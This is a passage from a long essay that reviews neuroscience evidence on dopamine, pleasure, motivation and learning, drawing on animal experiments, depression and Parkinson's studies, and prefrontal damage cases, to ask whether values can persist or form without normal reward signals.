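Opioids do change liking. Morphine increases rats' liking reactions and reduces their disgust reactions, whether researchers give it to the whole body or inject it into the nucleus accumbens. Drugs that boost dopamine have neither effect. The small site in the accumbens where opioids increase liking overlaps with one that responds to anandamide, a substance the brain makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge report in *‘Liking’, ‘wanting’, and learning in reward* that injecting anandamide there more than doubled both liking reactions to sugar and food intake. A chemical that raises liking can therefore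 also raise wanting.

Losing dopamine therefore removes much of an animal's tendency to seek rewards, but the animal can still enjoy sweetness, tell a better taste from a worse one and prefer the better one when both are within easy reach. This counts against the once-popular hypothesis that dopamine produces pleasure, which its own author later withdrew. It also limits what dopamine loss can prove about values, because an animal without dopamine still responds to outcomes with pleasure and disgust. A preference that survives in such an animal is consistent with the ground-truth claim, unless dopamine is taken to be the only reward signal that fixes values.

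### Sweet tastes in people

People can say how much they like a taste, so researchers can look for the same pattern in patients. In *Sweet liking in patients with Parkinson's disease* (2013), 20 patients and 20 healthy people of similar age rated sugar solutions ranging from barely sweet to 30 percent sugar. The two groups found the solutions equally pleasant, and similar proportions liked the strongest one best. Other findings are more mixed. *Determinants of Sweetness Preference*, a review, lists one study that found no difference and another in which patients and healthy people differed only at the higher concentrations. A second review, *Sucrose Preference Test as a Measure of Anhedonic Behavior*, reports that patients' ratings of sugar stay normal while their craving for sweets may increase.

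Smells are a partial exception. According to *A Multisensory Deficit in the Perception of Pleasantness in Parkinson’s Disease*, patients rate pleasant odors as less pleasant than healthy people do, and unpleasant odors as less unpleasant. Parkinson's disease also damages the sense of smell, so a weaker sensation could explain both changes without any loss of pleasure. But the same article reports that up to 46 percent of patients have anhedonia, a rate far too high to dismiss just because patients still enjoy the taste of sugar. Parkinson's patients also keep much of the dopamine supply to the nucleus accumbens, unlike Berridge and Robinson's rats, and many take L-dopa.

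Raising dopamine signaling in healthy people doesn't seem to make sweetness more enjoyable. In *Enhanced Taste Recognition Following Subacute Treatment*, 40 volunteers spent about two weeks taking either a placebo or pramipexole, a drug that imitates dopamine at some of its receptors. Those on pramipexole identified tastes slightly more accurately. If anything, their pleasure and disgust were weaker, but that difference disappeared after adjustment for nausea, a side effect of the drug.

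Depressed people's results on sweet-taste tests are close to normal on average, with some exceptions. *Unipolar Depression Does Not Moderate Responses to the Sweet Taste Test* (Dichter, Smoski and colleagues, 2010) compared 12 depressed and 15 healthy adults, none of whom was taking antidepressants. Participants sipped, swished and spat out 25 samples of sugar water, the strongest about two and a half times as sweet as Coca-Cola. As the samples became sweeter, pleasantness ratings changed almost identically in the two groups, with a difference of 0.04 standard deviations. The depressed group then had about 11 weekly sessions of behavioral activation, a therapy that encourages people to do more rewarding things and avoid less. Their average score on a standard depression scale fell from 23.8 to 8.7, but their response to sugar stayed the same.

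However, Dichter and colleagues' main measure, the slope of the logarithm of pleasantness across concentrations, could miss a general loss of pleasure. If depression halved every rating, the slope would not change. Studies that compare the ratings themselves are better suited to detecting such a loss. *Hedonic and disgust taste perception in borderline personality disorder and depression* found no significant difference between 29 depressed and 27 healthy women who tasted juice, quinine and water. *Taste dysfunction as a predictor of depression in schizophrenia* pooled four studies of sugar ratings, with 222 participants. Depressed people rated sugar 0.53 standard deviations lower, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.11 lower to 0.05 higher, and results varied widely between studies. The pooled result is therefore consistent with anything from no loss of pleasure to a large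 one.

Facial expressions, the nearest human counterpart to the rat experiments, do offer some evidence that depression reduces pleasure in taste. *Factors Affecting Consumer Food Preferences* used software to measure the expressions of 40 depressed and 40 healthy people as they tasted samples. The depressed group's "happy" expression was 78 percent weaker at a sweet taste, although the groups' ratings of it did not differ. It was also 57 percent weaker at a sour taste and 72 percent weaker at a salty one. A drop across such different tastes looks more like a sad or inexpressive face than a specific loss of pleasure in sweetness. Adults, unlike newborns, also control their expressions.

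The test has some value as a measure of pleasure. Bedwell, Spencer and colleagues (2019), in *The Sweet Taste Test*, note that its results change when the brain's opioid receptors are manipulated, as expected from the rat evidence. But averages can hide the patients who matter most here, those who have lost sensory pleasure. *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research* reports that people with more physical anhedonia, who enjoy bodily pleasures less, found sugar less pleasant. So some depressed people have probably lost sensory pleasure, though most have not. Sugar is also only one pleasure, and Dichter and colleagues cite several experiments in which depressed people responded less to pleasant pictures.

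### What is missing in anhedonia

The standard diagnostic criteria describe anhedonia as a loss of interest or pleasure in usual activities, which covers several problems that can occur separately. A woman who turns down dinner with old friends may have lost pleasure, so that she would feel nothing if she went. She may instead have lost anticipation, so that she cannot imagine enjoying an evening she would enjoy. Or she may look forward to the dinner but be unable to make the effort to dress, travel and talk.

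Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2023), in *The relationship between depressive symptoms and positive emotional anticipation of goal achievement*, measured anticipation in 263 undergraduates. Each student listed four things they wanted to achieve and four they wanted to avoid. One group predicted how happy, satisfied and pleased they would be if they succeeded. The other group rated how much they felt those emotions while imagining success. Students with more depressive symptoms gave lower ratings in both groups and pictured success less vividly. The sample was students with varying levels of symptoms rather than diagnosed patients, but the result fits earlier studies of depressed people that Anderson and colleagues review.

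Low anticipation of pleasure can maintain itself. The woman who stays at home never gets the pleasant surprise that would raise the value she expects from dinner with friends, even if she could still enjoy it. Behavioral activation would break this cycle by getting patients to act before they feel like it. The improvement in Dichter and colleagues' patients is consistent with that explanation but does not establish it, because the study had no untreated depressed group for comparison.

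Depressed people also respond less to reward when they have to learn from it. In some experiments, participants make difficult judgments and earn money for correct answers. Healthy people become more likely to give the answer that pays, while depressed people shift less or not at all. *Reduced hedonic capacity in major depressive disorder* (Pizzagalli, Iosifescu and colleagues, 2009) used this method to study anhedonia. The task can't show whether depressed people get less pleasure from winning or get the usual pleasure and learn less from it, although the title attributes the problem to pleasure.

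*All Goals Are Equal* (Leduc-Cummings, Milyavskaya and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies in which 666 students listed 2,546 goals and rated their progress one, four or eight months later. Depressive symptoms had no significant effect on progress in two of the studies and a small negative effect in the pooled data from all three. Most of the 16 goal features tested, which included importance, difficulty and specificity, did not alter this effect. These results rely on self-reports, though, and in the one-month study fewer than half of the students completed the follow-up. Those who dropped out may well have been the ones who had given up on their goals.

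### The goals depressed people list

A depressed person could lose pleasure, anticipation or effort and still regard the same things as worth pursuing. Dickson, Moberly and Kinderman tested this directly in *Depressed people are not less motivated by personal goals* (2011). They recruited 23 adults with major depression through health services in northwest England, and 26 adults from the same region who had never had it. Participants had 90 seconds to complete the sentence "In the future it will be important for me to" with as many goals as they could, and another 90 seconds to list things they would try to avoid. They then rated each entry from 1 to 7 for its importance, its likelihood and their control over it.

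Dickson and colleagues expected the depressed group to list fewer goals to achieve and more things to avoid because, according to an influential theory, depression weakens the motivational system for pursuing rewards and strengthens the one for avoiding harm. Neither difference was statistically significant.

| Average | To achieve: depressed | To achieve: never depressed | To avoid: depressed | To avoid: never depressed |
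|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number listed | 6.8 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Importance | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Likelihood that it will happen | 4.9 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Control over the outcome | 4.7 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.3 |

Depressed participants thought they were less likely to achieve their goals than never-depressed participants did, and tended to think the things they wanted to avoid were more likely to happen. They also felt they had less control over their goals, and this was the largest difference, at about one standard deviation. Dickson and colleagues also asked participants why their two most important goals would or would not succeed. The never-depressed group gave more reasons for success than for failure (4.5 and 3.7), while the depressed group gave nearly equal numbers (4.3 and 4.2). The groups did not differ significantly in fluency on a warm-up task that involved writing down words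 beginning with F.

In *Reduced Specificity of Personal Goals and Explanations for Goal Attainment*, Dickson and Moberly (2013) examined how people worded their goals. Two judges who did not know each person's group counted a goal as specific if it had an explicit aim and mentioned a time, a place or people, so finishing some review forms this evening qualified but being happy did not. Only 9.6 percent of the depressed group's goals to achieve something were specific, compared with 28.4 percent in the other group. The depressed group also gave vaguer reasons for expecting success. The 21 patients and 24 other participants probably overlap heavily with those in the 2011 study, since the recruitment and age ranges match. The finding that both groups listed equal numbers of goals is therefore not independent confirmation of the earlier result.

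Vague goals could explain part of the gap between caring and acting, because it is harder to know what to do next when the goal is to be happy than when it is to finish the forms tonight. They also leave room for the database reply, since someone could recite "to be happy" or "to be a good parent" from memory without currently caring about either.

Anderson and colleagues provide a sharper test because they measured importance and expected pleasure in the same people. Students with more symptoms said they were less motivated, expected less pleasure from achieving their goals, and felt less when imagining success. But they did not rate the goals as significantly less important to their life story. The essay *Human Values ≠ Goodness* roughly equates values with the yearning felt on imagining something. By that definition, these students valued their goals less, though not by their own ratings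 of importance. A defender of the ground-truth claim can say the importance rating is a stored copy that has not been updated to match the weaker feeling. The rating could equally be the judgment of someone who suspects that the feeling is wrong, as a person should if music, friends and work all lose their appeal at once.

### How pessimism stops action

Lower expectations of success can stop a person from acting even if their values have not changed. Suppose a goal is worth 10 to someone and pursuing it has a downside of 5, whether or not they succeed. At a 70 percent chance of success, the expected gain is $0.7 \times 10 - 5 = 2$, so they pursue it. At 40 percent, it is $0.4 \times 10 - 5 = -1$, so they drop it even though the goal is still worth 10 to them.

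The pessimism that Dickson and colleagues measured was milder. If their scale from 1 to 7 corresponds evenly to 0 to 100 percent, never-depressed participants put their chance of achieving a goal at about 75 percent on average, and depressed participants at about 65 percent. For a goal worth 10, that difference lowers the expected value from 7.5 to 6.5, so it would stop someone from pursuing the goal only if the effort it required fell between those two values. Pessimism about outcomes alone is therefore unlikely to explain why someone has stopped doing nearly everything.

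Low control can do more damage. The calculation above assumes that the goal never comes about unless the person works for it. Usually it might, so what counts is how much difference the effort makes:

$$\text{gain from trying} = (p_{\text{try}} - p_{\text{not}}) \times \text{worth} - \text{cost}$$

Someone who expects a 70 percent chance of success if they try, and a 30 percent chance if they don't, gains $(0.7 - 0.3) \times 10 - 5 = -1$ by trying. They are as optimistic about trying as before, but they do nothing because they think their effort makes too little difference. The two groups also differed most on control.

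Blunted reward would also stop the same person from trying. If the goal were worth only 4 to them, the expected gain at a 70 percent chance of success would be $0.7 \times 4 - 5 = -2.2$. An experimenter could tell this person from the pessimist by guaranteeing that the effort will succeed. The pessimist would then gain $10 - 5 = 5$ and go ahead, while the person with blunted reward would still lose 1 and refuse. A study of goals that included such an offer would measure what Dickson and colleagues could only infer from ratings.

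### How much the goal lists can bear

The 2011 study's sample of 49 people is large enough to rule out a large drop in how important depressed people consider their goals, but not a modest one. Its averages and spreads imply, with 95 percent confidence, that depressed people's true average rating is between about 0.4 points below and 0.6 points above that of other people. The data are also consistent with depressed people having about one fewer goal. Anderson and colleagues cite a later study by Dickson's group in which depressed people listed fewer goals to achieve, as depressed adolescents had in earlier research.

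The wording of the task is a bigger problem than its size. Participants completed a sentence about what would be important to them, so they were bound to rate their entries as important. A patient who once cared about twenty things and now cares about six could still fill the page in 90 seconds and rate every entry a 6. Participants could also list a goal without doing anything to pursue it. Dickson and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures conscious goals and may miss the motives behind spontaneous behavior.

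The later study also found that depressed people let go of unattainable goals more easily and had more trouble taking up new ones. This seems to conflict with the 2011 paper's suggestion that patients remain painfully attached to goals they don't expect to reach. Both can be right if letting go means no longer trying. A man who has stopped trying to reconcile with his brother may still think reconciling would be the best thing that could happen to him.

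Depression is a poor stand-in for the loss of reward signaling. Dichter and colleagues cite brain imaging studies that found weaker responses in depressed people's reward regions, but not every meta-analysis has found a consistent difference, and many patients seem to enjoy sugar about as much as other people do. Their reward signals may still support some of their values. If so, their lists of goals are little evidence of whether values could outlast those signals, though they are still good evidence that a person can stop pursuing something and still think it matters.

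Some patients do say that they no longer care. Loss of interest is one of the diagnostic criteria for depression, and people who have lost interest in everything are probably the least likely to volunteer for a study of their goals. A patient who says "I don't care about my work anymore" may have stopped valuing it, but may also mean that the work no longer produces any feeling, or that they see no chance of doing it well. Recovery would help to separate these possibilities. A patient who returns to the work with the same conviction as soon as the depression lifts, before any new success or pleasure in the job, probably never stopped valuing it. If the conviction returns only after new success or pleasure, the depression had changed the value itself, or at least the stored estimate behind it.

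## Whether new preferences can form without normal reward signals

New preferences are a better test of the database reply than surviving ones, because the brain can't have stored them before the reward signal was lost. They are hard to test for in dopamine-deficient mice, which hardly move between doses of L-dopa and so can't show in a maze what they have learned. L-dopa gets the mice moving, but it does so by restoring dopamine, the signal the experiment has to exclude.

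Richard Palmiter's laboratory at the University of Washington used caffeine to test whether mice with almost no dopamine can learn. Caffeine blocks receptors for adenosine, a chemical that dampens brain activity, and a moderate dose makes these mice walk about and eat while their dopamine remains very low. The researchers train the mice on caffeine and later test them on L-dopa, which restores dopamine. The mice should start the test as beginners if they need dopamine to learn, but choose correctly right away if they need it only to act on what they know.

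Caffeine may partly substitute for dopamine, since many of the adenosine receptors it blocks are on neurons in the striatum that also have dopamine receptors. But in *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006) think caffeine is unlikely to reproduce the brief, regulated release of dopamine that the theory of reward prediction errors requires for learning.

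### The maze, morphine and lever experiments

In *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005) trained dopamine-deficient mice to find food in one arm of a T-shaped maze. On caffeine, the mice chose between the arms at random. When they entered the correct arm, they ate all the food, although they took about three times as long to approach it as mice on L-dopa. When the caffeine-trained mice were then given L-dopa, they preferred the correct arm on the first day of testing. This is weaker evidence than a preference on the first trial would be, because a mouse with dopamine can begin to learn within the day. Still, the simplest explanation is that the mice had learned where the food was while they had almost no dopamine, but had lacked the drive to get it.

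Hnasko and colleagues removed the need to move during training. For three days they injected each mouse with saline in the morning and confined it to one compartment of a box for 25 minutes. In the afternoon they injected it with morphine and confined it to another compartment, with a different color, floor and smell. The dopamine-deficient mice trained without dopamine or caffeine. They received caffeine only before the tests at the start and end of the experiment, when they could wander the whole box.

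After training with 5 or 10 milligrams of morphine per kilogram of body weight, the dopamine-deficient mice preferred the morphine compartment about as strongly as normal mice did. At 2.5 milligrams they showed no preference. But when the experimenters repeated the training at this low dose and gave L-dopa, which restores dopamine, instead of caffeine before the tests, the mice preferred the morphine compartment. So the mice had learned from the low dose too, but they did not act on what they had learned without dopamine.

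Other experimenters have abolished morphine place preference in rodents by giving a dopamine blocker with the morphine. Hnasko and colleagues reply that many such blockers can themselves make a place unpleasant or interfere with learning. Their own experiment avoids that problem, but their mice still received a reward signal, since morphine increases liking. The experiment therefore shows that pleasure can create a new preference without dopamine, but it can't show that a preference would form without pleasure.

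The lever experiment had a different result. Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues gave ten dopamine-deficient mice L-dopa and taught them, over seven days, that pressing either of two levers delivered a food pellet. They then made only one lever work. Lights blinked above it, and each press delivered a pellet and triggered two beeps. Pressing the other lever turned off the lights and stopped the working lever from delivering food for 20 seconds.

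In phase one, which lasted 12 daily sessions of 20 minutes, five mice received L-dopa before each session and five received caffeine. The L-dopa group pressed the working lever more and more, while the caffeine group never came to prefer it. In phase two, all ten mice received L-dopa for another 12 sessions. If the caffeine group had learned the rule in phase one, it should have preferred the working lever from the start of phase two. Instead, its preference developed gradually, much as it had in the L-dopa group during phase one.

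| Experiment | Training without dopamine | Choices on caffeine | Choices on L-dopa |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze | On caffeine, the mouse walks to an arm and eats | Random | Correct arm preferred on the first day |
| Morphine | With no caffeine, the mouse stays where the experimenter puts it | Morphine compartment preferred at the two higher doses | Morphine compartment preferred at the lowest dose |
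| Two levers | On caffeine, the mouse presses a lever and then fetches a pellet | No preference | Preference develops over several sessions |

The caffeine group learned faster in phase two than the L-dopa group had in phase one. Robinson and colleagues accept that these mice may have learned something about the levers and the food while on caffeine. The mice had also spent 12 more sessions in the chamber by then, so familiarity might explain the difference. With five mice in each group, one or two fast learners could also have produced it.

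### Failed learning or weak motivation

The text of the lever study states that mice without dopamine were "unable to learn this instrumental task," but its abstract concludes that they were less motivated to obtain reward. Both could be true, because weak motivation during training could have stopped the mice from learning. If they had learned the rule and only lacked the motivation to use it, L-dopa would have revealed their knowledge at once, as it did in the T-maze.

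Robinson and colleagues' observations suggest how. After pressing the working lever, mice on L-dopa went straight to the food tray and reached it in under five seconds on average. Mice on caffeine roamed the chamber and seemed to find the pellet by accident, taking longer as the days passed. They ate every pellet they earned, so they had not lost their appetite, but they ate long after the press that had earned it.

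Suppose the discount factor in the standard learning rule is 0.9 per second and a pellet is worth 10 when the mouse eats it. A press five seconds earlier should have a value of $10 \times 0.9^5 \approx 5.9$. If the mouse takes a minute to find the pellet, the press should have a value of only about 0.02, which leaves almost nothing to learn. Real discounting is probably less steep, but a longer delay would still lower the value of the press.

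This could also explain why the same kind of mouse succeeded in the other two tasks. Even a slow mouse is still in the left arm of the maze when it eats there, and still in its compartment when the morphine takes effect, whereas a lever press is over before the food arrives. An experimenter could check this by delivering each pellet at the lever. If mice on caffeine then learned the rule, their slowness had been the obstacle. If they still failed, dopamine is probably needed to learn which action produces food but not to learn where food is.

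The loss of dopamine could also have had a more direct effect, by keeping the mice from learning. During pretraining on L-dopa, they had learned that both levers brought food. An animal without an error signal would keep both value estimates and continue to treat the levers alike, roughly as the caffeine group did.

In a second experiment, Robinson and colleagues restored dopamine to only part of the brain. They used mice in which an inserted stretch of DNA disables the gene for making dopamine. They injected the dorsal striatum with a virus carrying an enzyme that removes the insert. The virus traveled along the nerve fibers to the dopamine neurons that supply this area and switched their gene back on. All 13 treated mice passed the pretraining, and they learned the two-lever task as well as 11 normal mice. In later tests, seven of them also worked as hard as normal mice, even when 300 presses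 earned only six small pellets.

This is surprising because, as Dudhabhate and Costa note, dopamine resembles a reward prediction error most clearly in the pathway to the nucleus accumbens, which received very little dopamine in these mice. Rats that lose dopamine in the accumbens also usually stop working when a reward takes many presses. Robinson and colleagues suggest that a small remaining supply in the accumbens may have been enough, or that the mice's brains adapted during the months after the injection. The treated mice's dopamine neurons were also alive and could still release other chemical messengers, unlike those of rats with toxin lesions. The rescue shows that dopamine in or near the dorsal striatum is sufficient for the task, but because it restored dopamine during both training and testing, it doesn't show whether the dopamine was needed for learning, motivation or both.

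Results from mice with a subtler defect fall between these. *Adaptor protein-3 produces synaptic vesicles that release phasic dopamine* examines how dopamine neurons release dopamine in bursts, and describes mice in which researchers inactivated the gene VPS41 in those neurons. The mice learned to find food in a T-maze, but more slowly than normal mice, both when the food was always in the same arm and when a visual cue marked the correct arm.

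Slow improvement in a maze may reflect weak responding rather than slow learning, though. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* presents evidence that a burst of dopamine at a cue affects how strongly an animal responds on that same trial. A mouse with weaker bursts could therefore know where the food is and still look like a slow learner. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a later test with normal dopamine.

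### Rewards that guide choice without dopamine

Even in an animal with normal dopamine, a reward can change the next choice without acting through dopamine. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, trained mice on a two-step task. The mouse first poked its nose into a left or right port. One choice usually led to an upper reward port and the other to a lower one, but in 20 percent of trials each led to the opposite port. At any time, one reward port might give a reward on 80 percent of visits and the other on 20 percent, and these odds sometimes reversed without warning.

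Suppose choosing left usually leads to the upper port, but on this trial it leads to the lower port, where the mouse gets a reward. A mouse that repeats whatever came before a reward would choose left again. The trained mice tended to switch to right, which usually leads to the lower port. Recordings of their dopamine neurons showed that they had also learned how rewards at the two ports were related. After a reward at the lower port, reaching the upper port produced less dopamine, as if the mice had inferred that the upper port was now the less rewarding one.

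Blanco-Pozo and colleagues then used light to activate dopamine neurons when the mouse learned whether it had won. This had no detectable effect on the next choice, although it should have acted like an extra reward if rewards change choices through dopamine. The same stimulation just after the left-or-right choice made mice more likely to repeat that choice, so the stimulation was able to affect choices. Inhibiting the neurons at the outcome did not change later choices either. Stimulation at the outcome did make mice start the next trial sooner, which fits dopamine's role in the drive to act.

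They propose that dopamine drives a slower kind of learning. In their computer model, one network represents the cortex and learns to predict what will happen next, which lets it track which port is giving rewards. A second network represents the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum, and uses reward prediction errors to learn what to do in each situation. After long training, a single reward changes the first network's activity, and the second network responds with a choice it has already learned. Similarly, people stay home on Saturday mornings without having to relearn the value of going to work.

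In this task, a reward is evidence about the world, specifically about which port is delivering rewards, whereas in Wentworth and Lorell's account it is evidence about what a person values. A single reward could be evidence of both, so an experimenter who sees a reward change an animal's choices can't conclude that the animal's values have changed. Inferring which port was delivering rewards also gave the mice no new preference for anything beyond the reward, which they wanted throughout; they changed only where they looked for it.

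### The dispute over what dopamine teaches

Dopamine may also support learning that doesn't involve reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine release while rats learned that one neutral cue predicted another. Release tracked the rats' errors in predicting these cues, although the cues had no value yet. One of the cues later came to predict food. In the final test, dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens reflected value the rats had inferred from the link between the cues. A cue can therefore gain value without ever having come before a reward, but only through its link to something that has.

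Another dopamine signal seems to strengthen whatever an animal repeats. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a sound was high or low. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse turned, and rose more when the turn was an unusual response to that sound. Rewards larger or smaller than expected made no significant difference. When the experimenters activated this dopamine input as mice made a particular choice after a sound, the mice became biased toward that choice.

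Greenstreet and colleagues' modeling and experiments indicate that this signal by itself cannot support reward-guided learning. Reward has to establish the right response before repetition can stabilize it. Repetition could then sustain a choice even after its reward has lost value. Someone who always takes the same route to work may have no preference for it, so observed choices may not reliably measure value.

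Researchers also disagree about how dopamine teaches an animal that a cue predicts reward. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played thirsty mice a short tone before a drop of sugar water. Trials were one minute apart for one group and ten minutes apart for the other. The ten-minute group began licking at the tone after about 9 pairings of tone and sugar water, compared with about 94 for the one-minute group. The ten-minute group also had far fewer pairings per hour, so both groups needed the same total training time. Dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many pairings in the ten-minute group.

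In the standard rule, the modeler chooses the learning rate $\alpha$, so the rule doesn't explain why it should rise in proportion to the time between rewards. Burke and colleagues propose that the brain learns backward from each reward, updating what it has learned about which cues came before, and that rarer rewards produce larger updates. If the same proportion held for levers, it would rule out one possible explanation for the results of the mice on caffeine. They pressed about half as often as the mice on L-dopa, but earning fewer pellets in the same 20 minutes should not have slowed their learning.

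In forward learning, the brain tracks the probability that food follows a bell, while in backward learning it tracks the probability that a bell came before food. If a bell rings 10 times and food follows each time, both probabilities are 1. If the experimenter adds 10 deliveries of food with no bell, the forward probability is still 1 but the backward probability falls to 0.5. Animals do respond less to the bell after such a change, as backward learning predicts. The standard theory can also explain this, because the extra food raises the animal's expectations between bells, so the bell brings less of an improvement.

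Qian, Burrell and colleagues tested the two accounts by announcing the extra food with a different cue. The standard theory predicts that the bell should then keep more of its effect, because the new cue keeps expectations low the rest of the time, and the experiment confirmed this. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on the experiment, concludes that dopamine signals prediction errors based on what the animal believes is happening. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* objects that the animals may have treated the two cues as the same. In that case, a cue would still have come before every reward, and backward learning would predict the same result.

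Whoever is right about the bell, destroying an animal's dopamine neurons may remove teaching signals about surprising movements and neutral events as well as the reward signal. If such an animal fails to form a preference, that is therefore weaker evidence that preferences need reward than it first appears.

### Children born with almost no dopamine

Children with AADC deficiency have had very little dopamine since birth, so any preferences they have cannot come from an earlier period of normal signaling. Severely affected infants are floppy and often cannot hold up their heads. They are irritable, sleep badly, and have hours-long attacks in which their eyes roll upward and their muscles stiffen. L-dopa does little for most of them because their bodies convert so little of it to dopamine. Many take drugs that activate dopamine receptors, usually with limited benefit.

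These children's distress shows that they experience some outcomes as bad even without normal dopamine. What they enjoy or seek is less clear, because a child who cannot reach for a toy may still like it, and a child in pain for hours a day has little chance to show pleasure.

In the gene therapy trial, the eye attacks stopped in six of the seven children within about three months of surgery. Most of the children gained head control, and families reported better mood and sleep. These changes make it easier for a child to seek and enjoy things, but they don't show which preferences the child already had. The trial mainly measured movement, symptoms and dopamine metabolism.

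A child who begins to reach for her mother after surgery may have preferred her for years, just as the mice in the T-maze knew the correct arm before they could act on it. Or she may have formed the preference only after dopamine returned. Researchers could find out by measuring, before surgery and between attacks, preferences that a child can show with almost no movement. They could record how long she looks at her mother and at a stranger, or film her face when she tastes something sweet. A clear preference then would show that it had formed with very little dopamine, but not that it had formed without pleasure or comfort.

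### Early and late damage to the prefrontal cortex

Moral and social values may depend more on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, than on dopamine alone. Adults who suffer damage there often make disastrous personal and financial decisions, but they can still say what a decent person would do. Saver and Damasio (1991) gave social and moral problems to one such patient, who had surgery for a brain tumor at 35. His answers were normal or better, although he had made disastrous decisions in his own life.

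*Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two young adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged in infancy. One, a woman, was run over by a vehicle at 15 months. The other, a man, had surgery for a tumor at three months. Both had ordinary intelligence and grew up in stable homes with siblings who developed normally, but they lied, stole, showed little guilt and made no real plans for the future. Unlike patients whose damage occurred in adulthood, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment.

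Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014) later compared a larger but still small group of early cases with adult cases. The people with early damage were more willing to endorse breaking a moral rule or hurting someone for their own benefit. Those with adult damage rejected such acts about as often as healthy people did, so they had kept the ordinary objection to selfish harm, which the early cases seemed never to have fully acquired. Adult damage can still affect moral judgment, however. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) found that six adults with this damage were unusually willing to approve of harming one person to save several.

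If the region belongs to reward signaling, the database reply predicts this pattern. An adult who loses the signal still has stored copies of the values learned from it, while an infant has not yet learned any to store. There is some reason to think the region does belong, because it receives dopamine from the midbrain and its activity in healthy people rises with how much they value what they are offered. The two patients in the 1999 study also kept choosing losing decks in a gambling game and did not develop the normal bodily signs of unease before a risky choice. Bad outcomes were failing to change their later behavior, and producing such changes is part of what a reward signal does.

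But both still pursued immediate pleasures, so their brains had not lost reward signals in general. The region may instead combine reward with other information, such as what will happen next year or how another person feels. A child without that ability could fail to learn morality even with every reward signal intact. If so, the early cases show that moral values need more than reward, but leave open whether those values are ultimately made of reward.

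Two patients are also too few to establish a general rule, and their injuries differed in extent and cause. Early damage can alter how the rest of the brain develops, and years of trouble at school and at home may have shaped what these patients learned about other people. The sample may also be biased, because a child who suffers such an injury and grows up considerate has little reason to visit a clinic that studies antisocial behavior. A study could avoid that bias by enrolling every child with this damage at the time of injury and following them into adulthood, but such injuries are so rare that this would take many hospitals and years.

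## What happens to preferences that were already learned

A rat that has pressed a lever for food for several weeks has a stored estimate of what pressing is worth. If an experimenter then blocks the rat's dopamine, that estimate might stay the same, fade, or be replaced as the rat learns that pressing is not worthwhile. Researchers have argued over these possibilities since the late 1970s, at first about whether food was still rewarding to these rats.

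### Pressing for food under a dopamine blocker

In a study published in 1978, Wise and colleagues gave the dopamine blocker pimozide to rats that were well trained to press a lever for food (reviewed in Wise, 2008, *Dopamine and Reward*). The rats took the drug on four test days, with ordinary training in between, and the lever delivered food throughout. On the first test day they pressed about as often as usual. On the second they began normally but gave up early in the 45-minute session, and on the third and fourth they gave up earlier still. Undrugged rats that received no food on the test days pressed 200 times on the first day, then 100, 50 and 25 times on the next three.

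To rule out a gradual build-up of the drug, the experimenters injected other rats with pimozide three times in their home cages and let them press the lever only after a fourth dose. These rats pressed as eagerly as rats taking the drug for the first time. The decline therefore depended on having eaten the food while drugged. Wise and colleagues inferred that the food had become less enjoyable. The idea that blocking dopamine takes away the pleasure of rewards became known as the anhedonia hypothesis.

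The rats gradually pressed less even though the food kept coming. Of the four failures that learning theory distinguishes, a blunted reward or a downward-biased error signal should produce this decline. Weakened action fits poorly because it would have slowed the rats from the first press, and a silent error signal would have left their pressing unchanged.

In the standard learning rule, the estimate of reward for the step closest to the reward falls first, and the estimates for earlier steps follow. An experiment with rats matches this order step by step. The rats ran down a two-meter alley to a box where they could press a lever for electrical brain stimulation, ten times in a day. On a dopamine blocker, they pressed at a normal rate for the first six trials, ran at normal speed for seven and left the start box promptly for eight.

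The lost estimate also seems to be of the action's value more than the reward's. Gallistel and colleagues found that after rats on a blocker had stopped making one learned response for brain stimulation, they would begin a second learned response for the same stimulation, making it at full strength before gradually giving it up too. If the rats had come to want the stimulation less and had planned accordingly, the second response should have been weak from the start.

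### Mason's objections and Wise's revision

Taking food away from rats on pimozide made them stop pressing sooner, which should not happen if the drug simply cancels the reward. *Pimozide-Induced Suppression of Responding* (Mason, Beninger and colleagues, 1980) tested this with groups of ten rats. Rats given pimozide and no food stopped sooner than both rats given pimozide with food and undrugged rats without food.

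This excludes a complete loss of reward but not a partial one. In the earlier example of a biased error signal, the estimate moves toward 6 if the food comes and toward −4 if it doesn't, while a healthy animal's estimate moves toward 0 without food, so the two effects add up, as Mason and colleagues observed. Another of their results is harder to explain this way. On the first test day, rats on the higher dose pressed less with food than undrugged rats did without it. The bias would have to be larger than the reward, or the drug must also have made it hard to keep pressing.

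Mason and colleagues next swapped the conditions. Rats that had pressed less and less over three test days on pimozide now had a session with neither the drug nor food rewards. Rats that had spent three test days without food rewards now received both food rewards and pimozide. Both groups pressed much more than on the previous test day. If each treatment had lowered the same stored estimate, pressing should have continued to decline.

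The rats may instead have learned that pressing was unrewarding while they were drugged. Extinction is tied to its setting, and the feeling of being drugged could be part of that setting. This would also explain why Wise's rats pressed normally on the drug-free training days but stopped sooner each time the drug returned. But it can't be the full explanation. In runway experiments by McFarland and Ettenberg that Wise reviews, rats given haloperidol, another dopamine blocker, ran normally for their reward that day but were reluctant to run the next day, after the drug had worn off.

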